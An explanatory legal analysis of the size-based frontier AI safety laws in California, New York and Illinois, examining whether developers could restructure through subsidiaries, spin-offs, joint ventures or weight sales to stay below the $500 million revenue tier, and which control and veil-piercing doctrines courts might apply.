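# Corporate structuring to escape size-based AI safety obligations

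## Which AI developers the size-based safety laws cover

Many laws, including labor, tax and banking rules, apply only to companies above a set number of employees, amount of revenue or value of assets. A legal test of this kind is called a size-based trigger. A company can sometimes fall below the threshold by changing its legal structure while its business stays the same. It can divide the business among several legal entities (splitting), turn a division into a separate company whose shares pass to other owners (a spin-off), or move the work into a company that it owns and runs with others (a joint venture).

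California, New York and Illinois now have laws on the safety of the most powerful AI models that place their heaviest duties on developers that exceed two thresholds, one for the computing power used to make a model and one for revenue of $500 million a year. The wording of these laws determines what a company could gain by restructuring and which threshold it would have to fall below.

California enacted the first of these laws, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, and which has applied since January 1, 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 and a thoroughly rewritten version in March 2026, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July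 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), and it also takes effect on January 1, 2027. A presidential order of December 2025 against state AI laws led several other states to retreat but did not stop these three, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a national standard in practice, since developers offer the same models in these states as everywhere else.

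### The compute line and the revenue line

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations computers perform while a model learns from data, and it roughly measures the effort and money that went into the model. All three states set the threshold at 10^26 operations. A hundred thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations per second, would reach it in less than twelve days of running continuously.

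GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative tracker's copy of the California act, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) trained using "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating ...". The total includes later fine-tuning by the developer. A frontier developer is "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A developer that has only started the training run qualifies if it intends to use that much computing power, regardless of its revenue. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenues, counted "together with its affiliates", exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries, though none of the three acts defines control.

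The amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat these definitions almost word for word, except that the Illinois act uses the present tense, defining a frontier developer as a person who "trains" a frontier model. On a literal reading, a company that trained such a model years ago and then stopped is still a frontier developer in California and New York, but its status in Illinois is arguable.

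The revenue test counts sales of every kind, so a retailer with $600 million in yearly sales becomes a large frontier developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model, even if it earns nothing from AI. Money from investors doesn't count as revenue. A startup that raises $5 billion, spends it all on training and sells nothing stays in the lower tier. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2027 becomes large on January 1, 2028, whatever it releases before then.

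### What each tier owes

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which all three states define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. The term "critical safety incident" covers only actual harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury after a theft of the model's parameters or a loss of control, and a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

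| Who owes it | Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Basic transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Every frontier developer | Report of critical safety incidents (24 hours if life is in imminent danger) | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
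| Every frontier developer | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every frontier developer | No retaliation against safety staff who report dangers | Yes | No such section | Yes |
| Large only | Published safety framework, with a yearly review | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |
| Large only | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments in the transparency report | Yes | Yes | Yes, in machine-readable form |
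| Large only | Summaries for the state of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large only | Anonymous internal channel for staff concerns | Yes | No such section | Yes |
| Large only | Registration with a list of owners, and a share of the regulator's costs | No | From January 1, 2027, renewed every two years | From January 1, 2027, renewed every year |
| Large only | Annual independent audit | No | No | From January 1, 2028 |
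| Large only | Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The tiers differ more than a reader would guess from the number of rows. The basic transparency report contains the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A company could copy most of this from its own product page, and none of it concerns danger. A large developer's safety framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability levels at which the developer would consider a model dangerous, the measures it would then take, its use of outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model parameters from theft. The developer chooses the content, but failing to follow the published framework is itself a violation.

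The gap is clearest when a company uses a model only internally. A developer must issue a transparency report when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. A company that trains a frontier model and keeps it in-house therefore does not have to issue one. Large developers must still send quarterly summaries on internal use, but a frontier developer below the revenue threshold does not, so the state would normally learn of its model only after a critical safety incident or from a member of staff.

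In all three acts, the civil penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must still file its basic report and report incidents, but none of the acts sets a fine for failing to do either. The acts leave duties under other laws in place, and an attorney general may be able to seek a remedy under those laws. California also lets employees sue any frontier developer for retaliation and recover attorney's fees if they win. Still, a developer that crosses the revenue threshold takes on new duties and becomes subject to fines for breaching the ones it already had. The fines are small relative to that threshold. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of $500 million, and a $3 million fine is 0.6 percent. A company that restructured to leave the upper tier would probably do so more to avoid disclosure, audits and outside scrutiny than to avoid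 fines.

New York added a registration requirement, and Illinois copied it. A large frontier developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its fee. If the developer is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more, or did in the past five years. If its parent trades on a stock exchange, the threshold is 50 percent, so the list will often be empty. The developer must renew the statement early if ownership of the model changes. Both states will publish the names of the companies that file and divide the cost of administration among them, so when one developer drops out of the tier, the rest pay more. A developer can be penalized $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement.

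These statements are less useful for detecting avoidance than their ownership lists suggest. Neither act requires them to cover subsidiaries, sister companies or their revenue, although both agencies may demand more information. Only developers that are already large must file, so a company that considers itself below the threshold files nothing, and nobody routinely checks its calculation. The daily penalty also applies to anyone who develops or operates a "large frontier model", a term that neither act defines.

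Of the three laws, only the Illinois act routinely has an outsider check a developer's account of itself. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first becomes large if that is later, the developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's transparency and framework rules. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, describes every material deviation from the rules and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

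Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes two further limits on New York's act, neither of which California's law has. The act covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts both Empire AI, a public-private research consortium, and academic research at accredited New York universities.

### How the revenue line arose

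California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047 of 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It did not consider the developer's revenue, which became a criterion only later. Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models, and warned that smaller, specialized ones could prove "equally or even more dangerous". He then convened a group of academics, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. In its June 2025 report, the group accepted training compute as an easy first filter but advised against relying on it alone.

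SB 53 was meant to put that report into law, and at the start of July 2025 it still had only a compute test. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, set out amendments that added a revenue test, agreed with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener. To qualify as a "large developer", a company would also need more than $100 million in annual gross revenue. The committee took the number from a proposal that Anthropic had published nine days before the hearing.

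Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* gave two examples of a possible cutoff: annual revenue of around $100 million, or research and development or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. The committee adopted only the revenue cutoff. The spending cutoff would have covered a well-funded developer with few customers, and Anthropic has kept it as an alternative in its later proposal for federal rules, *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

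Amendments of September 5, 2025 raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis of the bill, written for a hearing on September 11, lists the increase among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, opposed the bill, and three more trade associations opposed it unless it was amended. The same amendments removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and ended the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the act covers. The new figure looks like the product of a negotiation, since the committee gives no calculation for it and no evidence that a developer with $400 million in revenue would struggle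 with duties that one with $600 million could bear.

The September amendments raised the revenue threshold for the heavier obligations fivefold, to $500 million, but they also created the two tiers, so developers above the compute threshold owe the basic duties even if their revenue is below $500 million. Under the July version, developers below the revenue threshold owed nothing.

New York's legislature initially measured a developer's size by its computing costs rather than its revenue. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on computing for at least one frontier model and more than $100 million overall. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate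 specificity". According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she opened negotiations with a text nearly identical to California's SB 53, and legislators won back a handful of stronger provisions. On March 27, 2026, Hochul signed amendments that replaced the spending test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. They also dropped the audit requirement, a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and penalties of up to $30 million.

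The switch from a spending test to a revenue test matters a good deal for avoidance, because spending on training is hard to separate from the training itself, while revenue can arise years later and in a different company. A company with no sales that has spent $150 million on computing for one model above 10^26 operations was a large developer under the first RAISE Act. Under the amended act, it belongs to the lower tier until it or an affiliate earns enough revenue. But the old test counted a model as a frontier model only if its computing cost more than $100 million, so falling prices would gradually have taken 10^26-operation models out of the law. The amended act removed that condition.

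Illinois kept the $500 million threshold, which had become the standard by the time it legislated, but restored the audit requirement that the other two states had dropped.

### The case for sparing smaller developers

Two arguments support the revenue threshold. The first is that it spares smaller companies a regulatory burden. SB 53's findings refer to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and according to the committee's July analysis, the amendment was meant to protect startups. The second argument is based on risk. Anthropic wanted exemptions for small developers whose models carry a low risk to national security or of catastrophic harm.

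The argument that these obligations burden small developers has some force for an annual audit, which takes staff time and money whatever the company's size. It has less force for a safety framework, which the developer writes itself. The argument also assumes that small developers are short of money, which is doubtful for the developers of models this large. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act both set a threshold of $100 million in training costs, which a model had to meet in addition to the 10^26 compute threshold. A company that can finance training on that scale has substantial funds, even if it has little revenue.

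The danger a model poses justifies a compute threshold better than a revenue threshold, because a model's capacity to help someone build a weapon does not depend on its developer's sales in the previous year. The compute threshold already excludes companies that train only small models, so the revenue threshold affects only developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model that the legislature classes as frontier. A defender of the revenue threshold can reply that 10^26 is a fixed number, that the leading developers will move well beyond it, and that a company just above it may soon be far behind them. That is a fair point, but it is a reason to raise the compute threshold.

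California's legislature found in the act that, in the future, models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk", and that more legislation may then be necessary. The July draft would also have required the attorney general to send the legislature a proposal promptly after finding such a danger, but the enacted version omits that duty.

### The European Union's model-based test

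The European Union's AI Act also has a basic tier and a stricter one for general-purpose models, but the stricter tier depends on whether a model poses "systemic risk". The default criterion is training with 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, according to the Working Group's account, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces in its September analysis. Under Annex XIII of the act, the regulator can also consider the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, the cost or energy of training, results on capability tests, and the model's reach in the European market, measured partly by whether it has 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the regulator to a dangerous model that doesn't meet the numerical criteria.

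The European classification does not depend on the developer's revenue. If a corporate group moves a model above the compute threshold into a new subsidiary with no income, the model keeps its classification and the subsidiary takes on the duties that come with it. In California, New York or Illinois, the same transfer also does not change whether the model meets the compute threshold, but the heavier duties depend on whether the subsidiary and its affiliates together earned more than $500 million. Almost all the opportunity to avoid obligations through corporate structuring comes from this revenue test. Under the European test, a developer might dispute how much computing went into a model or how far it reaches, but changing who owns the developer does not help.

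### California's yearly review

SB 53 requires a yearly review of its thresholds. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must tell the legislature whether and how the act's three key definitions should change: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department can only advise, and changing a threshold requires a new statute. The July draft would have let the attorney general set a new threshold by regulation.

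Under the act, the department should choose a simple definition that lets developers work out before training or release whether the law covers them, and lets people outside the company verify the answer. A revenue threshold makes coverage fairly easy to determine in advance, because a company knows by January what it earned the previous year. But it is hard to verify when the developer is private, because outsiders see neither its accounts nor a full list of the companies under common control with it.

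Under the mandate, the department must keep the definition of a large frontier developer aimed at "well-resourced frontier developers". That phrase could turn out to be the most important in the mandate, because resources include more than revenue. A company with billions of dollars from investors and few sales is well resourced in the ordinary sense, so the department could cite the phrase in recommending a test based on spending or funds raised. In its September analysis, the committee expected the review to be at least that broad, extending to criteria based on what models can do.

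New York and Illinois have slower versions of the same mechanism. Their agencies must publish yearly reports that include any recommended changes to the law, starting in January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois. New York's Department of Financial Services can also write rules to implement the state's act and add reporting requirements. California gave no agency this power. The provision granting it doesn't mention the $500 million figure, but the department could use the power to make large developers disclose their affiliates.

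## Subsidiaries, spin-offs and joint ventures under the control test

A company that restructures to get under the $500 million threshold gains nothing if the law still counts the revenue of its parent or partners. Under all three acts, whether that revenue counts depends on control, but none of them defines the term, so the outcome is certain for only some structures.

An invented group shows the differences. A parent company, P, has $20 billion in yearly revenue and has never trained a frontier model. It wants one trained with 3 x 10^26 operations, three times the compute threshold. If P did the training itself, it would be a large frontier developer from the day the run began. Its lawyers compare three alternatives:

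- (a) A wholly owned subsidiary with no revenue trains the model.
- (b) P spins off its AI division, which then trains the model. Other owners receive 85 percent of the shares, while P keeps 15 percent and an exclusive licence to use the model.
- (c) P and another company, Q, set up a joint venture to train the model, and each owns half of it. Q has only $100 million in revenue, so the venture's status depends on whether P's revenue counts.

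### The wholly owned subsidiary

The subsidiary trains the model, so it is a frontier developer. P owns all its shares and can replace its directors at will, which is control under any definition in use. The subsidiary has no revenue, but P's $20 billion counts toward its total, so it is a large frontier developer. Putting holding companies between P and the subsidiary doesn't help P, because the affiliate definition covers control through intermediaries. Keeping sales and research in separate subsidiaries doesn't help either, because P controls both, and common control makes them affiliates of each other.

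Using a plain subsidiary therefore does not avoid the duties, but it does change which company in the group owes them. The affiliate definition is used only to add up revenue. The duties fall on the frontier developer, which is the subsidiary, and the parent, P, does not take them on merely by owning it.

If P's staff use the subsidiary's model every day, the acts could treat that either as internal use, which the subsidiary would have to cover in its quarterly summaries, or as deployment to a third party, namely its own parent. In California and Illinois, the ban on retaliating against safety staff applies to the frontier developer, but P might be the company that employs those staff. They would then have to rely on general whistleblower law or argue that P is a developer too.

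That argument is reasonable, because none of the acts defines what it means to train a model. If P's engineers choose the data, write the code and start the run on P's computers, P has arguably trained the model, whichever company signed the contracts. The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), which held that a parent company is not liable for pollution from a subsidiary's plant merely because it controls the subsidiary, but is liable if it ran the plant itself. A court that applied this reasoning to AI would look at who ran the training.

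Splitting training among four subsidiaries poses a harder problem than assigning it to one. Suppose each subsidiary trains the same model in turn, using 0.75 x 10^26 operations, and passes it to the next. The finished model took 3 x 10^26 operations, so it is a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold, and none of the four has. The acts add up affiliates' revenue but have no similar rule for their computing power.

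The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", and the Illinois General Assembly adopted the same words. Four subsidiaries carrying out one parent's plan easily fit that description. SB 53 does not define "person", so California's attorney general would probably have to argue that the parent trained the model because it planned the whole run.

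### What control could mean

American law has at least three meanings of control that a court could borrow. The narrowest is majority ownership, where one company controls another if it holds more than half of the votes. This is easy to check from a list of shareholders, but it misses any company that a minority owner runs by contract.

Federal securities rules define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through shares, a contract or other means, even if the holder never uses that power. A shareholder with 20 percent may well have control if it picks the chief executive, and a shareholder with 51 percent may not if it has signed away its votes.

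The broadest definition of control comes from banking law. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a company controls another if it holds 25 percent or more of any class of voting shares, if it can elect a majority of the directors, or if the Federal Reserve finds that it exercises a controlling influence over management. The statute presumes that a company holding less than 5 percent does not have control.

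When an investor holds between 5 and 25 percent of a company's voting shares, the Federal Reserve applies presumptions of control from a 2020 rule. The more voting shares the investor holds, the fewer other ties it can have before the Federal Reserve presumes control. For example, it presumes that an investor with 5 to 10 percent of the votes has control once their business dealings make up 10 percent of the company's yearly revenue or expenses. That threshold falls to 5 percent for an investor with 10 to 15 percent of the votes, and to 2 percent for one with 15 to 25 percent. Board seats, shared executives and contractual vetoes can also trigger the presumption, which the investor can try to rebut.

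The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft federal statute by the policy writer Dean Ball, does define control. A party has control if it holds 25 percent or more of the voting interests, has the right to appoint a majority of the governing body, or has any other controlling influence. This definition is close to the one in the banking statute, but without the Federal Reserve's detailed presumptions.

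### The spin-off

If the new company's own staff run the training after the separation, the new company is the frontier developer and P is only a licensee. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that companies that only use, license or host others' models are not frontier developers under New York's act, and California's definition has the same wording.

The timing of the spin-off matters. If P starts the training run and spins off the division halfway through, P has "initiated the training" and is a frontier developer in its own right, with $20 billion in revenue. A company that had already trained a frontier model would likewise remain a large frontier developer in California and New York after a spin-off. However, its safety framework would have to cover only its own models, and the new model would belong to another company.

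Whether P's revenue counts toward the new company's total depends on how control is defined. Under a majority test, the revenue doesn't count, because P has only 15 percent. Under the securities test, it depends on the terms of the licence. A licence that only lets P sell the model gives P no power over management. If the licence also lets P approve the training plan, veto other customers, or take back the computers when dissatisfied, P may be able to direct the company's main business with few votes.

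P would struggle to avoid a presumption of control under the Federal Reserve's rules. With a 15 percent stake, it could do very little business with the new company before the presumption arose, and an exclusive licence is likely to provide most of that company's income. Even with a 6 percent stake, P would exceed the limit on business dealings. It would have to go below 5 percent, and even then some other ties, such as a contract to manage the company, could raise the presumption.

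The regulator can also reach P's revenue through P's shareholders. In a typical spin-off, the parent distributes the new company's shares to its own shareholders in proportion to their holdings. Suppose a founder holds 60 percent of P and every share carries one vote. The founder receives 60 percent of the 85 percent that P gives away, which is 51 percent of the new company. Through P, the founder also controls the remaining 15 percent, for a total of 66 percent. The founder now controls both companies, so they are affiliates even under the majority test. If P has no controlling shareholder, the regulator cannot make this argument and has to rely on the licence instead.

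The new company also has to pay for its training run, and P is the obvious source of the money. If P pays $600 million a year for its exclusive licence, the fees count as revenue, and the new company becomes large in its own right the year after, whether or not P controls it. Paying in computing time probably wouldn't avoid this, because accounting rules generally treat a barter as a sale at fair value. P could instead buy new shares or lend the money, neither of which produces revenue. But more shares, or a loan with conditions, would give P more power over the company and so tend to strengthen the case that P controls it.

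This is a smaller obstacle for a company that has other investors. If outside shareholders put in $3 billion and P pays a licence fee of $200 million a year, the spin-off could train the model and stay in the lower tier, provided that P has no power to direct it. This is the most promising of the three structures for avoiding the heavier duties, but nobody can tell whether it would succeed without reading the contracts.

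### The joint venture

The joint venture is a frontier developer if it does the training. But it may have few employees of its own, and P may lend it engineers and computers. The more P does, the stronger the argument that P trained the model itself or jointly with Q. New York and Illinois count a joint venture as a person, so a venture that exists only as a contract between two companies can still be a developer there.

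P's revenue is again the difficult part. Half the votes is not a majority, so a strict majority test would leave the venture with no controlling owner. Each partner's share is far above the 25 percent threshold in the Federal Reserve's tests and Ball's draft, so both partners control the venture under those rules, and its total revenue comes to more than $20 billion.

The securities test gives no single answer for equal partners. If the agreement lets P appoint the chief executive or cast the deciding vote on technical questions, P directs the management and is an affiliate. If the partners are truly equal, P can block the venture from acting but cannot make it act. Lawyers often call this negative control. Whether a power to block counts as a power to direct is open to argument, so one can say either that P and Q control the venture together or that nobody does.

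In New York and Illinois, the definition of a person largely settles this question. P and Q run the venture under a joint agreement, so they look like a group of persons acting in concert. If the group is a person, it controls the venture and is its affiliate. A defender of the structure could reply that the group itself has no revenue, since P's sales of other products have nothing to do with the venture. That reading would be strained, because a group consists only of its members, but no court has ruled on it.

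California's SB 53 gives less guidance, and the partners have a good argument from another statute. The state's consumer privacy law also has a size-based trigger, and it expressly covers a joint venture of businesses that each hold at least 40 percent. It also defines control by three tests: more than half of the votes in any class of shares, control over the election of most directors, or the power to exercise a controlling influence over management. Lawyers for the venture would say that the legislature knew how to cover a 50/50 company and did not do so in SB 53. The attorney general could answer that the privacy law at least shows what California legislators ordinarily mean by control, which includes a controlling influence.

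The table shows the results for P, assuming P has no controlling shareholder and P's staff did not do the training.

| Meaning of control | Subsidiary | Spin-off, 15 percent and licence | Joint venture, 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of the votes | P's revenue counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| Power to direct management | Counts | Depends on the licence | Depends on the agreement between the partners |
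| Federal Reserve's tests | Counts | Counts, unless P rebuts the presumption | Counts |
| Ball's draft | Counts | Depends on whether P has a controlling influence | Counts |

### Which meaning a court would probably choose

The securities-law meaning of "control" is the strongest candidate. Federal securities rules define an affiliate in almost the same words as the three acts, including the phrase about intermediaries, and SB 53's definition very likely comes from securities law. California's Corporations Code uses a similar definition of affiliate and, for most purposes, defines control as the power to direct management and policies. Courts often assume that a legislature used an undefined term in its established legal sense.

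SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes", according to the text that GovBuddy reproduces, which favors a broad reading. One purpose is to get information about the most advanced systems, and this supports counting P whenever it has real power over the developer. But the legislature's findings also mention sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, and a spin-off's lawyers would quote them. The lawyers would also argue that courts tend to interpret penalties narrowly, and that a company should be able to tell in advance whether it faces them.

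A court would find it much harder to adopt the banking presumptions, because figures such as 25 percent, or 2 percent of revenue, come from a particular statute and an agency rule written under it. A judge could treat controlling influence as part of the ordinary meaning of control, but could hardly read those numbers into SB 53. In California, whether a spin-off or joint venture counts as controlled will therefore most likely depend on the details of its contracts.

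New York could define "control" by regulation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the state's rulemaking authority as broad, and defining a term that the statute leaves open is a typical use of such authority. It would be much safer legally than changing the $500 million figure, which the legislature set itself. The state's Department of Financial Services already defines control in its cybersecurity regulation for banks and insurers as the power to direct management and policies, through ownership of stock or otherwise. The department also supervises banks, so its staff would be familiar with presumptions based on shareholdings.

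The office that would write such a rule is new. A September report by the local radio station WRFA, *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), described Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, as the first full-time hire of the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. The first companies to register may have to decide for themselves what control means.

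Illinois's act has no comparable rulemaking clause. Its agency could ask for a list of affiliates in the disclosure statement, but a spin-off that considered itself below the revenue threshold would never file the statement, so the agency would not learn of P's 15 percent holding.

### Which year's affiliates count

The acts count revenue from the preceding calendar year but do not set the date on which another company must be an affiliate. This can make a difference of up to a year for a group that changes its structure.

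Suppose that P completes its spin-off on December 30, 2027, and the new company starts training in January 2028. The test could count what the developer's current affiliates earned the year before. P's $20 billion would then no longer count in January 2028, because P is no longer an affiliate (if 15 percent and the licence do not amount to control). The test could instead count what the developer and its 2027 affiliates earned in 2027. The division was part of P for almost all of that year, so P's $20 billion would still count and the new company would stay large until the end of 2028.

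The alternative reading would better prevent a quick exit, but it would let P escape the heavier duties each year by forming a new company every January. If P created a subsidiary in January 2028 to train the model, that subsidiary would have had no affiliates in 2027, because it did not exist. A court is unlikely to accept that result, since the legislatures plainly meant to count parents with their subsidiaries. Counting present affiliates avoids the problem and also catches a small developer as soon as P buys it. The drawback is that a spin-off takes effect immediately.

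A legislature could close both gaps by counting anyone who was an affiliate in the preceding year or is one now. Without such a rule, a company that is below the line for one year could train, release and sell a frontier model before its status changed. Even a few months can be enough, since a hundred thousand chips that pass the compute threshold in less than twelve days would complete P's run in about 35 days.

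The same question arises when one partner leaves a joint venture. If P sells its half to Q in November, P is no longer an affiliate of the venture on January 1, even though P paid for the model and helped direct its training until the sale.

### Who is responsible after a transfer of the weights

The definition of a frontier developer applies to the person who trained the model, not to whoever later acquires its weights (the numerical parameters needed to run it). Suppose the spin-off trains the model in 2028, while it is below the revenue threshold, and then sells the weights and all other rights to P. P, which has $20 billion in revenue, now owns and operates a model trained with three times the compute threshold. But P did not train the model, so on Davis Wright Tremaine's reading of the definition, P is not a frontier developer if it only uses the model and offers it to customers.

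The seller remains a frontier developer, since it has trained a frontier model. It would owe a basic transparency report at the time of the sale, because giving another company the model to use counts as deployment. After the sale, it must still report critical safety incidents that involve its models, but it no longer owns this one and may not hear of an incident at P. P would hear of it but have no duty to report it. New York lets members of the public report suspected incidents, but that is a weak substitute for a report from the company that runs the model.

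The sale can partly defeat the plan, because the proceeds are revenue if selling a model is the new company's business. A $2 billion sale in 2028 would then make the company large in 2029. By that time, though, it may have no frontier model left for a safety framework to cover, or its owners may have closed it.

P could also buy the company that trained the model instead of buying the weights. The trainer would then be a wholly owned subsidiary, its revenue would be counted together with P's, and the full set of duties would apply. Either purchase can give P the same model for the same price, so it is hard to think of a safety reason for treating them differently.

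New York's legislature anticipated part of the problem. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* explains that the 2025 version exempted universities doing academic research but added a rule on transfers. If someone transferred the full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, the recipient became the large developer. An obvious way around this rule was for the seller to keep one right. The amended act contains no equivalent rule.

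The duty to renew a disclosure statement when a frontier model changes owners binds only developers that were already large, so it doesn't fill the gap in New York or Illinois. A regulator there might seek to impose on P the daily penalty for operating a "large frontier model", but that term is undefined, and the regulator would first have to persuade a court of its meaning.

P's position changes if it continues training the model. If it uses more than 10^26 operations of its own, it becomes a frontier developer. If it uses fewer, the modified model still counts as a frontier model because the total includes the original run, but P itself has not used the required computing power. Ball's draft avoids this difficulty by treating anyone who substantially modifies a model's parameters as the developer of the modified version. It also treats a company as a developer if it sets the objectives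 of training and directs others to carry it out, which would include P in many versions of the spin-off and the joint venture.

### The reply that courts can look past the structure

A standard objection to laws that regulate companies by size is that companies can restructure to avoid them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) address this objection in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which argues for regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. They imagine a developer that creates several companies and divides its research spending among them so that none exceeds the threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already have techniques against this, including veil piercing, substantive consolidation, the integrated enterprise test and the common control tests of banking law. They argue that these should work even better in AI, because so few companies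 are at the frontier (five to ten in the United States, by their estimate) that bad-faith evasion would be particularly obvious.

The sample wording in their proposal covers a developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, a test that would often catch the spin-off without any inquiry into control. The states instead adopted a revenue threshold, under which much more depends on the techniques that Ball and Ramakrishnan list, each of which was developed for another purpose.

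Shareholders are normally not liable for a company's debts. When a court pierces the corporate veil, it makes an exception and holds an owner liable. California courts do this if the company and its owner have such a unity of interest and ownership that they are not really separate, and treating them as separate would be unjust. Judges look for mixed bank accounts, too little capital for the business, shared offices and staff, and neglect of corporate formalities. New York courts require that the owner completely dominated the company in the transaction at issue and used that domination to commit a fraud or wrong that injured the plaintiff.

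Plaintiffs who try to pierce the corporate veil succeed fairly often, though the rate depends on the sample. Robert Thompson's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991) examined about 1,600 reported American cases and found that courts pierced the veil in about 40 percent. Peter Oh's *Veil-Piercing* (2010) found a rate of nearly one half in about 2,900 cases. The rate appears to be lower for parents and subsidiaries, and John Matheson's *The Modern Law of Corporate Groups* (2009) put it at about one fifth.

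These percentages are of little use in predicting how P would fare. They cover only disputes that reached a written opinion, not the many that the parties settled or never brought. Most of the plaintiffs were private parties trying to collect money from an owner, whereas an attorney general would want to add P's revenue to that of another company. In Thompson's sample, no court held the shareholders of a publicly traded company liable. A spin-off with thousands of shareholders, its own board and $3 billion in capital has almost none of the features that judges look for before piercing the veil. Wholly owned subsidiaries are the most open to piercing, but the affiliate rule already covers them.

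The strongest precedent for Ball and Ramakrishnan's position is probably *Anderson v. Abbott* (1944). At that time, shareholders of a failed national bank could owe an additional payment to its creditors. A holding company owned the shares in one such bank but couldn't pay, and the Supreme Court made the holding company's shareholders pay instead. It reasoned that people may not defeat a legislative policy by placing a corporation in between, whether or not they intended that result. A state attorney general could cite this reasoning against a structure that exists only to avoid a safety law. But the shareholders in that case still had the economic benefit of owning the bank, whereas P has given up 85 percent of the company in the spin-off.

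**The integrated enterprise test.** This doctrine is closer to what the AI laws need, because courts use it to decide whether related companies count as one employer. The federal ban on job discrimination generally applies only to employers with at least 15 employees, and the right to family and medical leave only to private employers with at least 50. An employee of a company with 12 workers may therefore have a claim only if the staff of a sister company count as well. Courts usually consider four factors:

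- how far the companies' operations depend on each other
- whether they have the same managers
- whether one office controls labor relations for both
- whether they have common ownership or financial control

No single factor is decisive, although many courts give the most weight to control over labor relations. In the joint venture, P and Q might well share operations and managers with the new company. In the spin-off, the licence makes the operations interdependent, but if P has been careful, the other three factors would favor treating the companies as separate.

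Not all courts accept the test. In *Papa v. Katy Industries* (1999), the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighboring states declined to combine affiliated companies on the basis of the four factors. It would combine them only if a creditor could pierce the corporate veil, if the parent had directed the unlawful act, or if the business had split itself up for the express purpose of avoiding the discrimination laws. The last exception is the kind of tool that Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind, and it would apply to the four subsidiaries that share one training run, but the plaintiff would have to prove that purpose. The decision interprets federal law, so it would not bind an Illinois state court applying the AI act.

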